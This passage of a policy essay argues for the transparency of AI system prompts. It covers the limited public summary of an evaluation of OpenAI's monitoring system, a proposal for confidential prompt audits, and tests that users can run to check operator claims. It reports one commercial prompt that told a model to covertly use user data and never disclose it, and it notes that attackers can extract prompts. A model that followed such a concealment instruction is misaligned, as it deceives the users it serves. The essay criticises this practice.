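The terms of publication were much stricter than those of access. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations they could tell readers about redactions independently, but here they could not. They expect more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying a CNBC report, adds that the pilot was not meant to provide full public transparency. It also reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent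 evaluators access similar to that of employees.

The restriction on disclosing redactions is hard to justify. Readers who can't tell whether anything important is missing don't know how far to trust the summary, and a sentence telling them whether it is would reveal no secrets. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated, states that, except where it notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

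Companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who later joins a rival could take what she has learned with her. Supervised devices protect files but not what she remembers. A confidentiality agreement and a waiting period before she works for a competitor would address this risk more directly than limits on what the public may read.

### Confidential review of prompts

Lin and colleagues propose in *AISPA* that developers submit each system prompt to an independent auditor before release. The auditor would check it for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. A prompt that met the standard would get a certificate. If a prompt failed, its developer would get a detailed report on how to fix it. The public would see only whether a product was certified.

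Their review of commercial prompts suggests that the auditor would often find instructions that work against users. About 40% of the products had at least one, although nearly all the prompts also contained at least one instruction that protects users. One prompt included an instruction never to reveal that the model was drawing on the user's information, and to work the information subtly into its answers. If the benefits assistant had that instruction, a claimant would be unlikely to discover that it kept notes about him, but an auditor who read the prompt would notice immediately.

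A certificate issued before release would not cover later edits. It should therefore include the prompt's digest and lapse when the text changes, with a quick review for minor edits. It would also cover only the text that the developer submitted, so it would not have covered the instructions that other code added to Grok's prompt in July 2025. The proposal would work better if the auditor reviewed a captured request instead of the prompt file alone.

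### Secrecy and disclosure

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a prompt can help attackers and competitors. Suppose the benefits assistant is prompted to flag any claimant who moved more than £5,000 out of savings in the past six months. A dishonest claimant who read the published prompt could move £4,900 to avoid being flagged.

Secrecy gives limited protection, though, since a determined attacker can extract secrets from most models' prompts. xAI and Anthropic publish some of their prompts and still sell the products. The security argument is strongest for details such as the £5,000 limit, and much weaker for a persona, a list of permitted topics or an instruction about length. The strength of the trade-secret argument probably depends on the product, since a long prompt for a coding agent may represent months of work.

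The case for disclosure is that people rely on instructions they can't see. Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about system prompts, and more than 70% gave trust as the central reason. Saying yes to such a question is easy, and few of these people would read a published prompt. But journalists and researchers would, and they could warn everyone else.

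Courts may need the prompt text too. Lin and colleagues describe a case in Shanghai in which two developers went to prison after writing and modifying system prompts to make a companion chatbot produce prohibited content. They conclude that whoever controls the prompt is legally responsible. One criminal case is limited support for such a broad conclusion, but a court can't apply that rule unless someone has kept the prompts and a record of who changed them.

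On balance, there is a good case for keeping some of a prompt's wording from the public, but hardly any for hiding that the prompt exists, when it changed, or whether the system has memory or web access. An operator can declare all of this, and others can test much of it without publishing the prompt:

| Declaration | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The prompt is the one that the evaluator tested." | An auditor compares the text in use with a published salted digest | Other software may add text |
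| "The input has 654 tokens before the user writes anything." | Compare this with the provider's token count | The provider may leave added text out of the count |
| "The assistant has no persistent memory." | Mention an invented name and look for it in later sessions | The assistant may save notes but rarely use them |
| "The assistant has no web access." | Publish an invented figure and ask about it | The assistant may search only certain sites |
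| "The public service runs the declared software." | Verify an attestation from the machine | Some components may run elsewhere |
| "No instruction in the prompt works against claimants." | An auditor reads the prompt in confidence | The public has to trust her judgement |

A claimant could run the memory and web tests himself. He would need figures from the operator to check the token count, and an auditor who had read the prompt to check the digest. Only the last declaration concerns what the instructions mean, so someone independent has to read them.
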